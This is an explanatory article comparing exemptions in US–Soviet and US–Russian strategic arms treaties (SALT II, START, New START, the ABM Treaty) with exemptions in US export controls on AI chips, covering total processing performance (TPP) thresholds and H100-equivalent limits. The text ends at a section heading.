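# Exemptions in arms treaties and exemptions for consumer, research and inference AI chips

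## What an exemption is and how missiles and AI chips are counted

An exemption in an arms treaty is a rule that leaves an item outside a limit that would otherwise cover it. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) wrote exemptions into the agreements that limited their long-range nuclear forces, including SALT II (1979), START (1991) and New START (2010). US export controls on AI chips, which began in October 2022, also contain exemptions, and proposed international limits on AI would add more.

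Exemptions arise because a limit needs a list of what counts, and most things governments want to limit closely resemble things with legitimate uses. A rocket that can carry a warhead to another continent can also carry a satellite into orbit. Air forces keep a few bombers for flight testing, and missile crews practise in training silos. A graphics processor does much the same arithmetic for a video game as for a language model. Counting all the similar items burdens activity that nobody meant to restrict, but leaving them out lets a government or company use them to rebuild the capacity it agreed to give up.

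### Four forms of exemption

Exemptions take four forms. New START had an example of each, mostly in the articles of the *New START Treaty* itself:

- Outright exclusion: the treaty did not apply to missiles that a country had developed and tested solely to intercept objects above the Earth's surface.
- Separate cap: bombers used for flight tests stayed out of the total for deployed forces, but each side could have no more than ten of them.
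- Exclusion conditional on use: test launchers, training silos and launchers at space-launch sites never counted as deployed, even with a missile inside.
- Removal by conversion: a type of bomber left the treaty once its owner had scrapped the last nuclear-equipped aircraft of that type or refitted it for non-nuclear weapons.

An item can be exempt from one limit and still count toward another. For example, New START excluded training silos from its limit on deployed forces but included them in its limit on deployed and non-deployed launchers combined.

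A loophole is a use of an exemption that fits its wording, or arguably does, but defeats the purpose of the limit, whereas a violation breaks the wording. SALT I, the 1972 agreement that froze the number of missile silos and capped submarine launch tubes, left a large gap that both sides could use lawfully. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the agreement ignored bombers and did not address warhead numbers, so both sides could put several independently targetable warheads on each missile. Each added warhead made the freeze on silos matter less.

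Chip controls have faced both loopholes and deception. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes export controls, set performance limits for AI chips in October 2022. It tightened them a year later, after learning that some chips the limits did not cover could train AI models nearly as well as chips they did cover, according to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Selling those chips had been lawful. In the same document, BIS warns of buyers who misstate a chip's performance to the factory that makes it in order to obtain a chip that the rules forbid them. Regulators can close a loophole by rewriting the rule, but new wording does little against a buyer who lies about the chip, so they also need a way to detect the lie.

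### Missiles, bombers and launchers

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile with enough range to reach another continent. The *SALT II Treaty* set the threshold at 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is a similar weapon fired from a tube in a submarine's hull. Heavy bombers are large long-range aircraft such as the American B-52 and the Russian Tu-160. Treaties call these weapons, together, strategic offensive arms, though neither START nor New START defined the term. In the official article-by-article analysis, *New START ABA*, "strategic" indicates forces generally of intercontinental range.

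A launcher is the silo, vehicle or submarine tube from which a missile is fired. Early negotiators had little choice but to count launchers rather than warheads. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* explains that nobody could verify the number of warheads without on-site inspection, which Moscow refused. Reconnaissance satellites could, at least in theory, find launchers.

Counting launchers also made sense even if the aim was to cut missiles. In a study of the coming START talks, the Congressional Research Service (1982) pointed out that cutting missiles but leaving their launchers in place would create a large potential for cheating. Missiles are easier to hide than silos, so a government could secretly put extra missiles into the silos and submarine tubes it had kept.

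In the State Department's text of the *START Treaty*, each deployed launcher is "considered to contain" one missile, whether or not it does. This rule made the count simple and hard to cheat, but it produced some odd results. After the United States deactivated its Peacekeeper missiles, the empty silos still counted as deployed launchers. So did 96 tubes on four Trident submarines, even after the United States converted them so that they could no longer hold ballistic missiles. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, lists both cases among the "implementation anomalies" that New START's drafters set out to remove.

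New START counted as deployed only those launchers that held a missile, apart from the test, training and space-launch exceptions. It set three limits for each side:

| What counted | Limit |
|---|---|
| Deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers | 700 |
| Warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed heavy bomber | 1,550 |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers | 800 |

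The limit of 800 was meant to restrain "break-out", a sudden return to higher numbers using equipment held in reserve. When a Trident submarine went into a long overhaul, its crew unloaded the missiles, which then no longer counted toward the 700, but the empty tubes still counted toward the 800. The more exact count required each side to notify the other whenever it put a missile into a launcher or took one out, and every missile carried a unique identifier that both sides could follow in a shared database.

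Even then, New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead by convention, although a bomber can carry many nuclear weapons. The choice of unit therefore leaves gaps in the count even without any exemptions.

### Training, inference and the parts of an AI chip

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Inference runs the finished model to produce text, images or decisions. The same chip can often do both, which is one of the main difficulties with exempting only inference hardware.

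The size of a training run is usually given in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A common reference point for chip performance is the H100, a data-centre chip from the US company Nvidia. It can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 320 years to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand would need just under twelve days, and longer in practice, because no large installation keeps every chip running at full speed. Developers therefore train large models on clusters, which are groups of chips networked to work on one task.

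A chip's usefulness for AI depends on its interconnect bandwidth and memory bandwidth as well as its arithmetic speed. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which chips pass data to one another. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips must exchange results at every step, so a slow connection leaves them idle. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads its own attached memory. It often sets the speed of inference, because a language model produces its answer piece by piece and reads its parameters again for each piece. A chip with modest arithmetic speed and fast memory can therefore be very good for inference but poor value for training.

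Rules differ in which of these properties they measure. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, measured clusters by both computing speed (above 10^20 operations per second) and networking (above 100 gigabits per second). The main US export measure for a single chip uses only arithmetic speed.

### Total processing performance and H100-equivalents

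The United States has changed its measure of computer performance before. In 2006 it dropped one called CTP after officials from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce concluded that it no longer served national security. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), CTP rated machines built from cheap, widely available processors on the same level as specially ordered high-end computers. With such a measure, regulators must either restrict ordinary trade or write exemptions for it.

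The measure for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The industry counts this as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. Manufacturers' data sheets normally include this doubling, in which case one can multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length.

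For the H100 the advertised figure is about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

At 16 bits the H100 does half as many operations per second as at 8 bits, so its TPP is the same, at 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800. The main control threshold is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

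Two rules keep manufacturers from choosing whichever TPP figure suits them. If a chip works at several bit lengths with different TPP values, the highest one counts. The calculation also uses the chip's speed for dense matrices, not the larger figure that some data sheets give for sparse ones, where the chip skips zeros. Another measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip's advanced silicon. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls into the strictest category if its performance density is 5.92 or more, so a manufacturer cannot avoid that category simply by making smaller chips of the same quality.

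Many proposals instead state their limits in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Such a limit also has to specify the number format. Suppose a chip does 500 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and runs no faster at 8 bits. An H100 does 989.5 trillion at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, so the chip counts as about half an H100 by the first measure and about a quarter by the second. A thousand such chips are then worth roughly 505 or 253 H100s, and an owner near a threshold would have reason to prefer the lower figure. Limits in plain operations per second have the same problem. The threshold of 10^20 operations per second in Executive Order 14110 corresponds to about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits or about 50,500 at 8 bits.

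TPP avoids much of this because it multiplies by the bit length and takes the highest value. But it leaves out interconnect and memory bandwidth, so two chips with equal TPP can be good for very different things.

### Why exempt AI hardware, and what to ask of an exemption

The simplest argument for exempting some AI hardware is that companies sell so many graphics processors that licensing each sale would overwhelm any agency. When the Bureau of Industry and Security widened its licence requirement for chip factories in 2025, it added three ways to avoid the requirement, to exclude "the substantial number of low-risk transactions" that the wider rule might cover. The US exempts gaming cards partly for a similar reason.

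Ansari rates inspection visits to data centres as feasible today but notes that they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. An inspector who sees enough to establish what a chip is doing may also see personal data, trade secrets or military work. A proposal to leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored would spare most small owners this intrusion.

The remaining reasons for exemptions are scientific and commercial. Climate and molecular dynamics simulations also run on powerful computers, and electricity use alone does not distinguish them from AI training. Broad controls also make manufacturers lose sales, possibly to foreign competitors.

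These are good reasons, but they apply equally to badly designed and sound exemptions. Five questions help distinguish the two.

1. Who classifies the item? Under New START, the two governments agreed on categories and showed each other the distinguishing features of new types. For chips, much depends on what the designer declares. BIS now presumes that an advanced chip leaving a contract factory is a controlled data-centre chip, unless an approved or authorised designer attests to its performance or the factory or an approved packaging firm attests to a low enough transistor count.

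2. Is there a total cap? New START allowed ten test bombers per side. The US rule that leaves out chips with a TPP under 4,800, if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres, sets no maximum number.

3. Are units added together? Applicants for US licences must add up the TPP of every chip in an export item, according to the copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026. A chip that needs no licence never enters such a sum, however many of them one buyer collects.

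4. What happens when the use changes? A missile moving into an operational silo changed category under New START, and its owner had to report the move. US chip controls rest on the assumption that authorities can verify a chip's use after sale and prevent buyers from pooling weaker chips. Ansari finds that the controls themselves provide neither ability.

5. Who inspects? New START gave each side the right to visit the other's missile, submarine and air bases, to confirm conversions, and to check that formerly declared sites had not returned to forbidden work. The rules on training compute that Ansari reviews in the European Union and the United States relied on developers' and cloud providers' own reports, with no independent technical means of checking them.

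## Space-launch boosters and converted missiles under SALT II and START

A long-range missile and a satellite launcher do nearly the same job. Both accelerate a payload using two or more stages, dropping each stage as its fuel runs out. An ICBM releases its payload at about 7 kilometres per second, on an arc that ends at the target. A satellite in low orbit needs about 7.8 kilometres per second. Engineers can usually make up the difference with a lighter payload or an extra stage. The Soviet R-7, the first ICBM, put Sputnik into orbit in October 1957, and a modified American Atlas missile carried John Glenn into orbit in 1962.

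Space-launch boosters and ballistic missiles differ mainly at the front end. A missile's warhead travels inside a reentry vehicle, which protects it from the heat of falling back through the atmosphere, while a satellite sits under a light cover that the rocket sheds on the way up. Some space rockets would make poor weapons because crews must fill them with very cold liquid fuel on an open pad shortly before launch. Former missiles are a harder case for arms control, since many use solid or storable liquid fuel and can stay ready to launch for years.

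### SALT II

Article VII of SALT II exempted launchers for space vehicles from the treaty's ceilings on ICBM and SLBM launchers, but neither side could convert a space launcher into an ICBM launcher of the kind the treaty limited. The exemption covered the pad or silo, and Article VII put no condition on the rocket launched from it.

SALT II set no maximum number of space launchers, although it did forbid a significant increase in test and training launchers. It provided for no inspections, so each side had to rely on "national technical means", the treaties' term for its own satellites, radars and listening posts. In 1979 this was probably enough, because most space rockets stood on large open pads that satellites could photograph and an enemy could easily destroy. The exemption would have been riskier in the 1990s, when Russia began to launch satellites from missile silos. By then it no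 longer mattered, because SALT II had never come into force and the United States had stopped observing its limits in 1986.

### START I's limits on launch sites

START, which the two governments signed in July 1991 and which entered into force in December 1994, replaced the open exemption with a separate cap. New START's rule that launchers at space-launch sites never count as deployed came from START, as the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation explained. These launchers and their missiles therefore stayed out of START's main limit of 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. Article IV, in the State Department's text, gave these sites limits of their own:

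| What START limited | Limit for each side |
|---|---|
| Space-launch facilities | 5 |
| ICBM and SLBM launchers at all of these facilities together | 20 |
| Silo and mobile ICBM launchers within that 20 | 10 (12 from July 2001) |
| ICBMs and SLBMs at any one facility | No more than the number of launchers there |
| Distance from ICBM bases and deployment areas | At least 100 km |

Silo and mobile launchers had the tighter cap, presumably because a silo protects a missile from attack and a mobile launcher can hide one. The rest of the permitted launchers could be SLBM launchers or soft-site launchers, which are fixed land-based launchers other than silos, such as open pads. Each side could keep soft-site launchers only at test ranges and space-launch facilities and had to eliminate any others within 60 days of the treaty's entry into force.

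The treaty limited the number of missiles at each facility because a launcher can fire more than once. Without that limit, either side could have kept a few permitted launchers and a large stock of missiles to reload them. The 100-kilometre rule prevented a government from running a launch site and an operational missile base as one complex. To add the boosters to its fighting force, the government would have had to move them a long way in view of the other side's satellites.

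START did allow part of an old missile base to become a launch site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, a copy of the American commentary on the treaty's 38 agreed statements, sets out the procedure:

1. The owner removed all strategic arms and support equipment from the base.
2. It eliminated every silo and every fixed structure for mobile launchers, except those on the land it meant to keep for space launches.
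3. It stopped all activity connected with strategic arms, and the other side inspected the base to confirm that it had closed.
4. It could then declare the remaining land a space-launch facility, but could never reopen the missile base.

The silos on that land did not have to be destroyed, but they counted toward the limit of ten. The Soviet Union had promised to destroy 154 silos for its largest ICBM, the SS-18, and could not use this procedure to keep any of them. It could keep other SS-18 silos for space launches only if it eliminated all the rest at the same base. Russia later launched satellites from a former missile base at Svobodny, in its far east.

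Article V barred both sides from flight-testing missiles equipped with reentry vehicles from space-launch facilities. This stopped a government from developing a new weapon under cover of its space programme. It did much less to make the boosters themselves unusable as weapons, since the Soviet Union had already tested missiles such as the SS-18 with reentry vehicles at other sites for years.

Article V also barred using ICBMs and SLBMs to put objects into the upper atmosphere or space for purposes that conflicted with existing international obligations. The most important of these was the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. START separately prohibited systems for placing nuclear weapons into full or partial orbit, so nobody could claim that an orbital bomb was a space launch. Because Article V barred only launches that broke another commitment, military satellites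 remained lawful and governments had wide freedom in choosing their payloads.

### How a booster stayed under the treaty

An ICBM or SLBM came under the *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* (1991) as soon as it left the factory. Under Article VII, it remained subject to the treaty's limits until its owner eliminated it or removed it by another agreed procedure, even if the owner assigned it to carry a satellite. Owners could choose how to make SLBMs and silo-based ICBMs inoperable, but they had to follow set procedures for missiles for mobile launchers, because these were harder for the other side to track.

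A launch also used up the missile. Some ICBMs came in a launch canister, a sealed tube that protects the missile and from which it is fired. START treated the canister as holding a missile from the time it left the loading plant until the missile had flown or the owner had removed it for elimination. An owner therefore could not simply declare a full canister to be space equipment.

An accountable missile did not always count toward the treaty's limit of 1,600. A missile waiting at a launch site was outside that total, but it was still subject to rules on where it could be, how many others could be kept there and what its owner had to report. The treaty's Notification Protocol, in a copy from the Federation of American Scientists, required each side to report changes in its declared data, including the number, type and location of the items and the date of the change. For an ICBM built for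 a mobile launcher, the report also had to include the missile's unique identifier. A missile that disappeared between a storage depot and a launch site would have left a discrepancy in these records.

The rules were looser for retired missiles, meaning types a government no longer deployed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the commentary, the limit on missiles at each launch site did not apply to them unless they were for mobile launchers. A government could therefore store more retired silo-based missiles at a site than it had launchers there. Launchers for retired missiles still counted toward the cap.

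Telemetry, the measurements that a rocket radios to the ground in flight, gave the other side a further check because an observer can use it to estimate the rocket's performance. Article X of START required the launching side to take these measurements in every flight test of an ICBM or SLBM and to broadcast all of them. The telemetry rules also covered a missile carrying a satellite, until the satellite reached orbit or escape velocity. After that, the owner could encrypt the satellite's signals and did not have to hand over recordings.

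### The Start rocket and the first-stage rule

To launch satellites with a missile, engineers usually add stages or change the front end. With enough changes, the owner can argue that it is no longer the same missile. Russia's Start rocket raised this problem because it combined all three stages of the SS-25, a road-mobile ICBM that Russians call Topol, with two new ones.

The parties dealt with the Start rocket in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC), where they settled practical questions about the treaty. In Joint Statement 21 of September 1995, which appears in the US State Department's *JCIC Joint Statements*, they confirmed that a space rocket containing the first stage of a listed ICBM or SLBM was subject to START as a missile of that type. A rocket that used only a missile's upper stages fell outside the treaty. The first-stage rule fitted START's existing rules,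 which already counted the first stage as the whole missile for any type stored in pieces.

The Start could also have changed how START counted ordinary SS-25s. The treaty treated an SS-25 as a complete missile in its canister. But if Russia kept a first stage apart from the other stages, except at a few permitted kinds of site, every SS-25 would from then on count as a missile stored in pieces. The Start's canister had two sections, one holding the SS-25's first and second stages and the other its third. The parties agreed that this would not change the status of other SS-25s, provided that Russia kept the two sections together until it prepared the rocket for launch.

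They backdated this arrangement by almost seven months to cover rockets that had left the Votkinsk factory after 1 March 1995. Russia had launched a Start in the meantime, and the flight had failed. The treaty's drafters had foreseen satellite launches on missiles, but the parties had to work out how to classify this hybrid after it had flown.

Joint Statement 21 exempted the owner of a modified booster from entering its technical data in the treaty database and from exhibiting it to inspectors. The booster also would not count as a new type of missile unless its owner flight-tested it with a reentry vehicle. In exchange, the owner had to supply technical data, development plans and, in advance, photographs (or drawings if the booster did not yet exist) so that the other side could recognise it.

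### Why the cap rose from ten to twelve

On 17 July 2001 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed Agreement 45, which the US State Department's *JCIC Agreements* reproduces. It raised the limit on silo and mobile ICBM launchers at space-launch facilities from ten to twelve, of which no more than ten could be mobile. The overall limit of 20 launchers did not change. Article IV of START had set the original figure "unless otherwise agreed", so the change took effect on signature, without an amendment to the treaty.

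The parties gave no reason in the agreement for the increase. The old rule already allowed all ten launchers to be mobile, and Agreement 45 kept the maximum for mobile launchers at ten, so only a country that wanted more silos could gain from the change. Russia is the most likely candidate. It had started commercial launches of the Dnepr, a converted SS-18, from a silo at Baikonur in Kazakhstan in 1999, while its Start-1 rockets flew from mobile launchers. If the old limit left too few places for silos alongside the mobile launchers, that would explain both the increase and the sub-limit. This is an inference from the numbers and the timing, and no published statement by the negotiators seems to confirm it.

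The increase was small next to the forces that START counted. At the end of that month Russia had 1,198 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and the United States had 1,299, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *START I Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2001), so twelve launchers equalled about 1 per cent of either total. The parties do not appear to have changed the cap again, since none of the ten later JCIC agreements that the US Department of Defense lists has a title concerning space-launch facilities.

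### The converted boosters and their flights

Both countries had surplus missiles that they would otherwise have had to store or destroy. Converting them gave Russia rockets that it could sell to foreign customers and gave the US government cheap launches for small satellites. The main boosters were these:

| Booster | Original missile | Launches | Of these, while START was in force |
|---|---|---|---|
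| Start and Start-1 | SS-25 | 7 (1993–2006) | 6 |
| Rokot | SS-19 | 34 (1990–2019) | 13 |
| Dnepr | SS-18 | 22 (1999–2015) | 13 |
| Minotaur I | Minuteman II | 12 (2000–2021) | 8 |

The Rokot total includes two early suborbital test flights. Together these boosters made about 40 flights in the fifteen years before START expired in December 2009, or fewer than three a year. The United States also built the larger Minotaur IV from Peacekeeper stages, but it first flew in 2010.

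These few dozen launches over fifteen years took up only a small part of the surplus and fitted easily within the caps. Neither side could have used the pace of its space programme to justify keeping hundreds of missiles ready at launch sites.

### Pegasus and newly built rockets

Pegasus, a small American satellite launcher, first flew in April 1990. A B-52 carried it aloft and dropped it before its first stage ignited. START was to ban air-to-surface ballistic missiles, and a three-stage rocket dropped from a bomber looks much like one.

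On 7 January 1991 the United States gave the Soviet negotiators a formal written statement on Pegasus. According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the commentary, the Americans pointed out that Pegasus was newly designed and manufactured. They argued that START did not apply to it because it did not meet the treaty's definition of a weapon-delivery vehicle or a ballistic missile. The Soviet side accepted this.

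START's rule on missile types explains the outcome. Once a country had flight-tested or deployed one ballistic missile of a type to deliver weapons, every missile of that type counted as a weapon-delivery vehicle, including an SS-25 carrying a satellite. No one had ever tested Pegasus with a weapon, so the rule did not cover it. The rule was fairly easy to apply because each side could watch the other's flight tests, whereas it would have struggled to prove what a rocket was capable of in principle. Its weakness was that a new rocket as powerful as an ICBM could stay outside the treaty until its owner tested or deployed it as a weapon.

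Owners of converted missiles had less freedom. A government needed the other side's agreement in the JCIC before it could launch a former ICBM or SLBM into space from a surface ship, or from an aircraft other than a heavy bomber. Without that agreement, the launch would have breached START's bans on ship-based and air-launched ballistic missiles.

The negotiators also planned for mobile launchers designed specifically for space rockets, although neither side had such launchers at the time. These launchers and their boosters had to look different from missile equipment, and the launchers could not hold an ICBM or SLBM. A country could not keep the launchers or boosters at a base for mobile ICBMs, and it could produce and store only as many as its space launches required. A country that met these conditions needed no permission, but the other side could complain if it thought the numbers exceeded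 any real need.

### Launching and selling converted missiles abroad

Article V of START barred each side from basing its strategic arms outside its national territory, and an agreed statement barred each side from transferring them to other countries. Both bans covered boosters that used an ICBM's first stage, because such boosters counted as ICBMs. This was an obstacle for companies that wanted to launch them from foreign sites or sell them to foreign space agencies.

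Joint Statement 21 allowed a country to move a converted missile to a space-launch facility abroad, and the missile's presence there did not count as basing. The country had to keep ownership and control of the rocket, its launcher and its support equipment. A foreign customer could therefore pay for a satellite launch but could not take possession of the rocket, which it might have copied or turned back into a missile.

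The transfer ban had one recognised exception, for an arrangement that predated the treaty and did not involve satellites. The United States was selling Trident II missiles to Britain and insisted that START would not restrict this. It could have used the arrangement to conduct extra tests by presenting some of its own launches as British. In July 1990 the chief US negotiator promised that any ICBM or SLBM launched from American soil would count as an American missile and be subject to all the treaty's rules. His Soviet counterpart said he was satisfied, according to the Federation of American Scientists' text.

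Commercial rivalry added to the pressure for restrictions, because launch companies feared that governments would undercut them with rockets taxpayers had already paid for. In the Commercial Space Act of 1998, the US Congress allowed agencies to use surplus ICBMs as space launchers only if, among other conditions, doing so saved money compared with a commercial launch and complied with arms-control obligations. These conditions partly explain why Minotaur mostly served government customers while Russia sold Dnepr and Rokot flights on the world market.

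### Did anyone use the exemption to hide weapons?

There appears to be no public record of either government accusing the other of keeping a hidden strike force at a space-launch site under START. The disputes that arose were about classification: whether the Start was an SS-25, how to treat its divided canister, and whether a rocket abroad was "based" there. In each case, both sides already knew that the rockets existed and what they were for.

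The absence of accusations is only limited evidence of compliance, because START did not allow inspections of space-launch facilities. When part of a missile base became a launch site, inspectors could return to the rest of the former base but not the launch site. If a crew there had fitted warheads to a few boosters, the other side might not have found out.

The caps limited what such a deception could achieve. Suppose Russia had filled all 20 permitted launchers with missiles carrying ten warheads each, the most START allowed on any missile:

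20 × 10 = 200 warheads

Russia's deployed forces had 5,858 attributed warheads under START in July 2001, so the hidden force would have added about 3.4 per cent. Most of the launchers would also have been at known sites, where an attacker could have targeted them from the start. Russia would have risked the treaty for a gain that made little difference to the nuclear balance.

Several other conditions made larger schemes difficult. A missile stayed in the treaty's records until its owner launched or eliminated it, so a government could not build up a reserve by relabelling missiles as boosters. Each launch destroyed a booster in view of the other side's satellites and radars. The ban on reentry vehicles protected against secret weapons development, but it would have been a poor safeguard on its own because the boosters came from missiles already proven as weapons. The low cap and the continued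 accounting did more to keep the exemption safe, and neither required knowing how the owner intended to use the rocket.

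## Capped allowances for test and training launchers

Every missile force needs some launchers and missiles that are not on alert. Missiles age in storage, and the fullest test of an old one is to fire it. A few times a year, the US Air Force takes a Minuteman III from an operational silo, replaces its nuclear warhead with an unarmed one carrying instruments, and launches it from Vandenberg in California towards Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. Designers also need launchers to test new missiles, and crews need places to practise loading and launching without handling a live weapon.

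A test launcher is the easiest of these items to use in war, since it is built to fire real missiles. With an armed missile, target data and a link to military headquarters, it works much like an operational launcher. The first American ICBMs to go on nuclear alert, in October 1959, were Atlas missiles at Vandenberg, which was also a test and training base. A training silo takes more work because the owner would have to replace the dummy missile it normally holds with a live one. A test or training bomber can already fly and may lack only weapons and the equipment to carry them.

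### Fifteen launchers under the ABM Treaty

Anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems use radars and interceptor missiles to destroy incoming warheads. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), known as the ABM Treaty, allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to each deploy such systems in two areas, with no more than 100 launchers in each area. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area, according to Dawn's *The ABM Treaty*. Article IV exempted systems used for development or testing at "current or additionally agreed test ranges", but limited each side to a total of 15 launchers across all its test ranges.

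The 15 launchers allowed for testing equalled 15 per cent of the force that each side could deploy after 1974. The allowance was safer than that percentage suggests, because an interceptor protects only the region around it. In the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the American delegation listed the existing test ranges as White Sands in New Mexico, Kwajalein, and Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. Interceptors at Kwajalein could not protect Washington, and Sary Shagan was far from Moscow. Article V also banned systems for reloading launchers rapidly, so a large stock of interceptors beside the 15 launchers would have been of little use.

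Article IV had two weak points. It capped launchers at test ranges but not radars, although large radars took years to build and were the slowest part of any new defence. It also did not name the ranges. When the Americans presented a list of them in April 1972, the Soviet delegation neither confirmed nor corrected it, replying that both sides understood what a test range was and that national technical means could identify the current ones.

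### The 15 per cent rule in SALT II

The two governments began with a vaguer promise on offensive missiles. A statement attached to SALT I in 1972 barred any "significant increase" in ICBM and SLBM test and training launchers but did not define the term. Article VII of SALT II, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), repeated the promise, and an agreed statement in the full text defined a significant increase as 15 per cent or more. A country with 60 such launchers could add eight but not nine. The same rule applied separately to test and training launchers for heavy ICBMs, very large missiles that included the SS-18.

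The percentage was less exact than it appears, because the treaty did not state how many test and training launchers each side already had. The two governments agreed to update their shared database only for arms under the main limits. Each side would have had to work out the other's starting number from its own intelligence.

The parties could use exempt launchers only for testing, including research and development, or for training. Neither side could convert them into ordinary ICBM launchers, and any replacement for a launcher at a test range also had to be at a test range. This time the parties named the ranges for ICBM tests: Cape Canaveral and a site near Santa Maria, California (Vandenberg) in the United States, and Tyura-Tam and Plesetsk in the Soviet Union. Each had to notify the other of any new range.

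A launcher at a test range was not necessarily a test launcher. At its Tyura-Tam test range, the Soviet Union had 18 launchers for fractional orbital missiles, which put a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completes a circuit. SALT II banned these missiles and required the Soviet Union to dismantle or destroy 12 of the launchers within eight months of the treaty's entry into force. It could convert the other six to test modernised missiles, and they would then come under the rules for test launchers. SALT II never entered into force, so the deadline never took legal effect.

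The treaty capped test aircraft at 16 per side. These airplanes, equipped to test long-range cruise missiles or air-launched ballistic missiles, did not count toward the main limit of 2,400 launchers and bombers (2,250 from 1981). Each side had to report how many of each type it used and could replace an airplane only after losing or dismantling it.

### Separate numbers under START I

START I replaced the percentage with a fixed number for each category. Article IV, in the State Department's text, set the following limits:

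| Item | Limit for each side |
|---|---|
| Test launchers | 45 until December 2001, then 40 |
| Fixed test launchers within that total | 25, then 20 |
| Mobile test launchers within that total | 20 |
| ICBMs and SLBMs at test ranges | 35 until December 2001, then 25 |
| Silo and mobile training launchers | 60 |
| Mobile ICBM launchers at training facilities | 40 |
| Test heavy bombers | 20 |
| Training heavy bombers, heavy bombers for non-nuclear weapons and former heavy bombers together | 75 |
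| Items put on static display after signature | 20 ICBM and SLBM launchers, 20 missiles, 20 launch canisters and 20 bombers |
| Bombers converted into ground trainers after signature | 5 |

Static displays are museum pieces and monuments. Ground trainers are bombers that crews train on without flying. Each side had to list the displays and ground trainers it had in July 1991, but these did not count toward the new allowances.

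The 60 training launchers were separate from the 40 mobile launchers at training facilities, which were real launchers. A mobile training launcher was a vehicle that could not fire a missile and had to look different enough from a real launcher for satellites to tell them apart. Both kinds of mobile launcher could hold only training models of missiles. START also banned launches from training silos, but it did not require the owner to make the silos incapable of launching, a requirement it did impose on mobile training launchers.

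Test launchers had to stay at test ranges. Launchers on trains were an exception, because testing a rail-mobile missile means moving it along a railway. One train at a time, carrying up to three test launchers, could leave a range for no more than 30 days. Each side could have only one training silo at an operational missile base for each type of missile there. Each side had to base its test bombers at flight-test centres and factories, and store nuclear weapons for bombers at least 100 kilometres from any place where training bombers were based.

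START also covered deployed mobile launchers that visited a test range with their missiles. The owner could either count such a launcher toward the limit on test launchers or keep it in the main count. A launcher kept in the main count could stay no longer than 45 days, and no more than three road-mobile and three rail-mobile launchers could be at one range on these terms.

### The largest force the allowance could supply

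Suppose a party to START had tried to turn its test and training equipment into a fighting force after December 2001. The missiles available at once would have been those already at its test ranges. Adding every test bomber, and assuming that warheads were at hand, gives:

25 missiles + 20 test bombers = 45

This is 2.8 per cent of START's main limit of 1,600. With the maximum of ten warheads each, the 25 missiles would have carried 250, about 4 per cent of the treaty's limit of 6,000.

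With months to prepare, the party could have aimed higher by bringing missiles out of storage. The upper bound assumes that all 60 training launchers were working silos and that the party used its whole shared allowance of 75 for training bombers:

| Source | Launchers or bombers |
|---|---|
| Test launchers | 40 |
| Training silos | 60 |
| Mobile launchers at training facilities | 40 |
| Test bombers | 20 |
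| Training bombers | 75 |
| Total | 235 |

The total is 14.7 per cent of 1,600. It excludes display items and ground trainers, which could not fire or fly without major work.

A force of 235 would have mattered, but the party could not have assembled it without breaking other rules. The 140 launchers needed 140 missiles, 115 more than its test ranges could lawfully hold. START did not allow live undeployed missiles at training facilities, so an inspector or satellite analyst who found even one there would have had proof of a violation. The cap on missiles thus limited a quick deception more than the cap on launchers did.

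### New START's shared total

New START dropped most of these separate caps. It always classed test launchers and training silos as non-deployed, so they and any missiles and warheads on them did not count toward the limits of 700 and 1,550 on deployed forces, but the launchers did count toward the combined limit of 800.

A country with 700 deployed missiles and bombers had 100 places left under the limit of 800. Test launchers and training silos counted toward those 100, as did empty operational silos, spare mobile launchers, undeployed bombers and submarines under repair. The United States expected to have up to two Trident submarines in overhaul at a time, according to the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation. Each then had 24 launch tubes, so two would have taken 48 of the 100 places.

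New START's shared total gave each government a reason to limit its test and training launchers, because every extra test silo meant giving up a launcher elsewhere. Under START, a government lost nothing by filling its quota. New START was looser in that it let a government have more than 40 test launchers if it kept fewer operational ones. It also excluded soft-site launchers from the 800, so an open pad at a test range could fire a missile without counting toward any of the treaty's three main totals.

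### Complaints about test ranges

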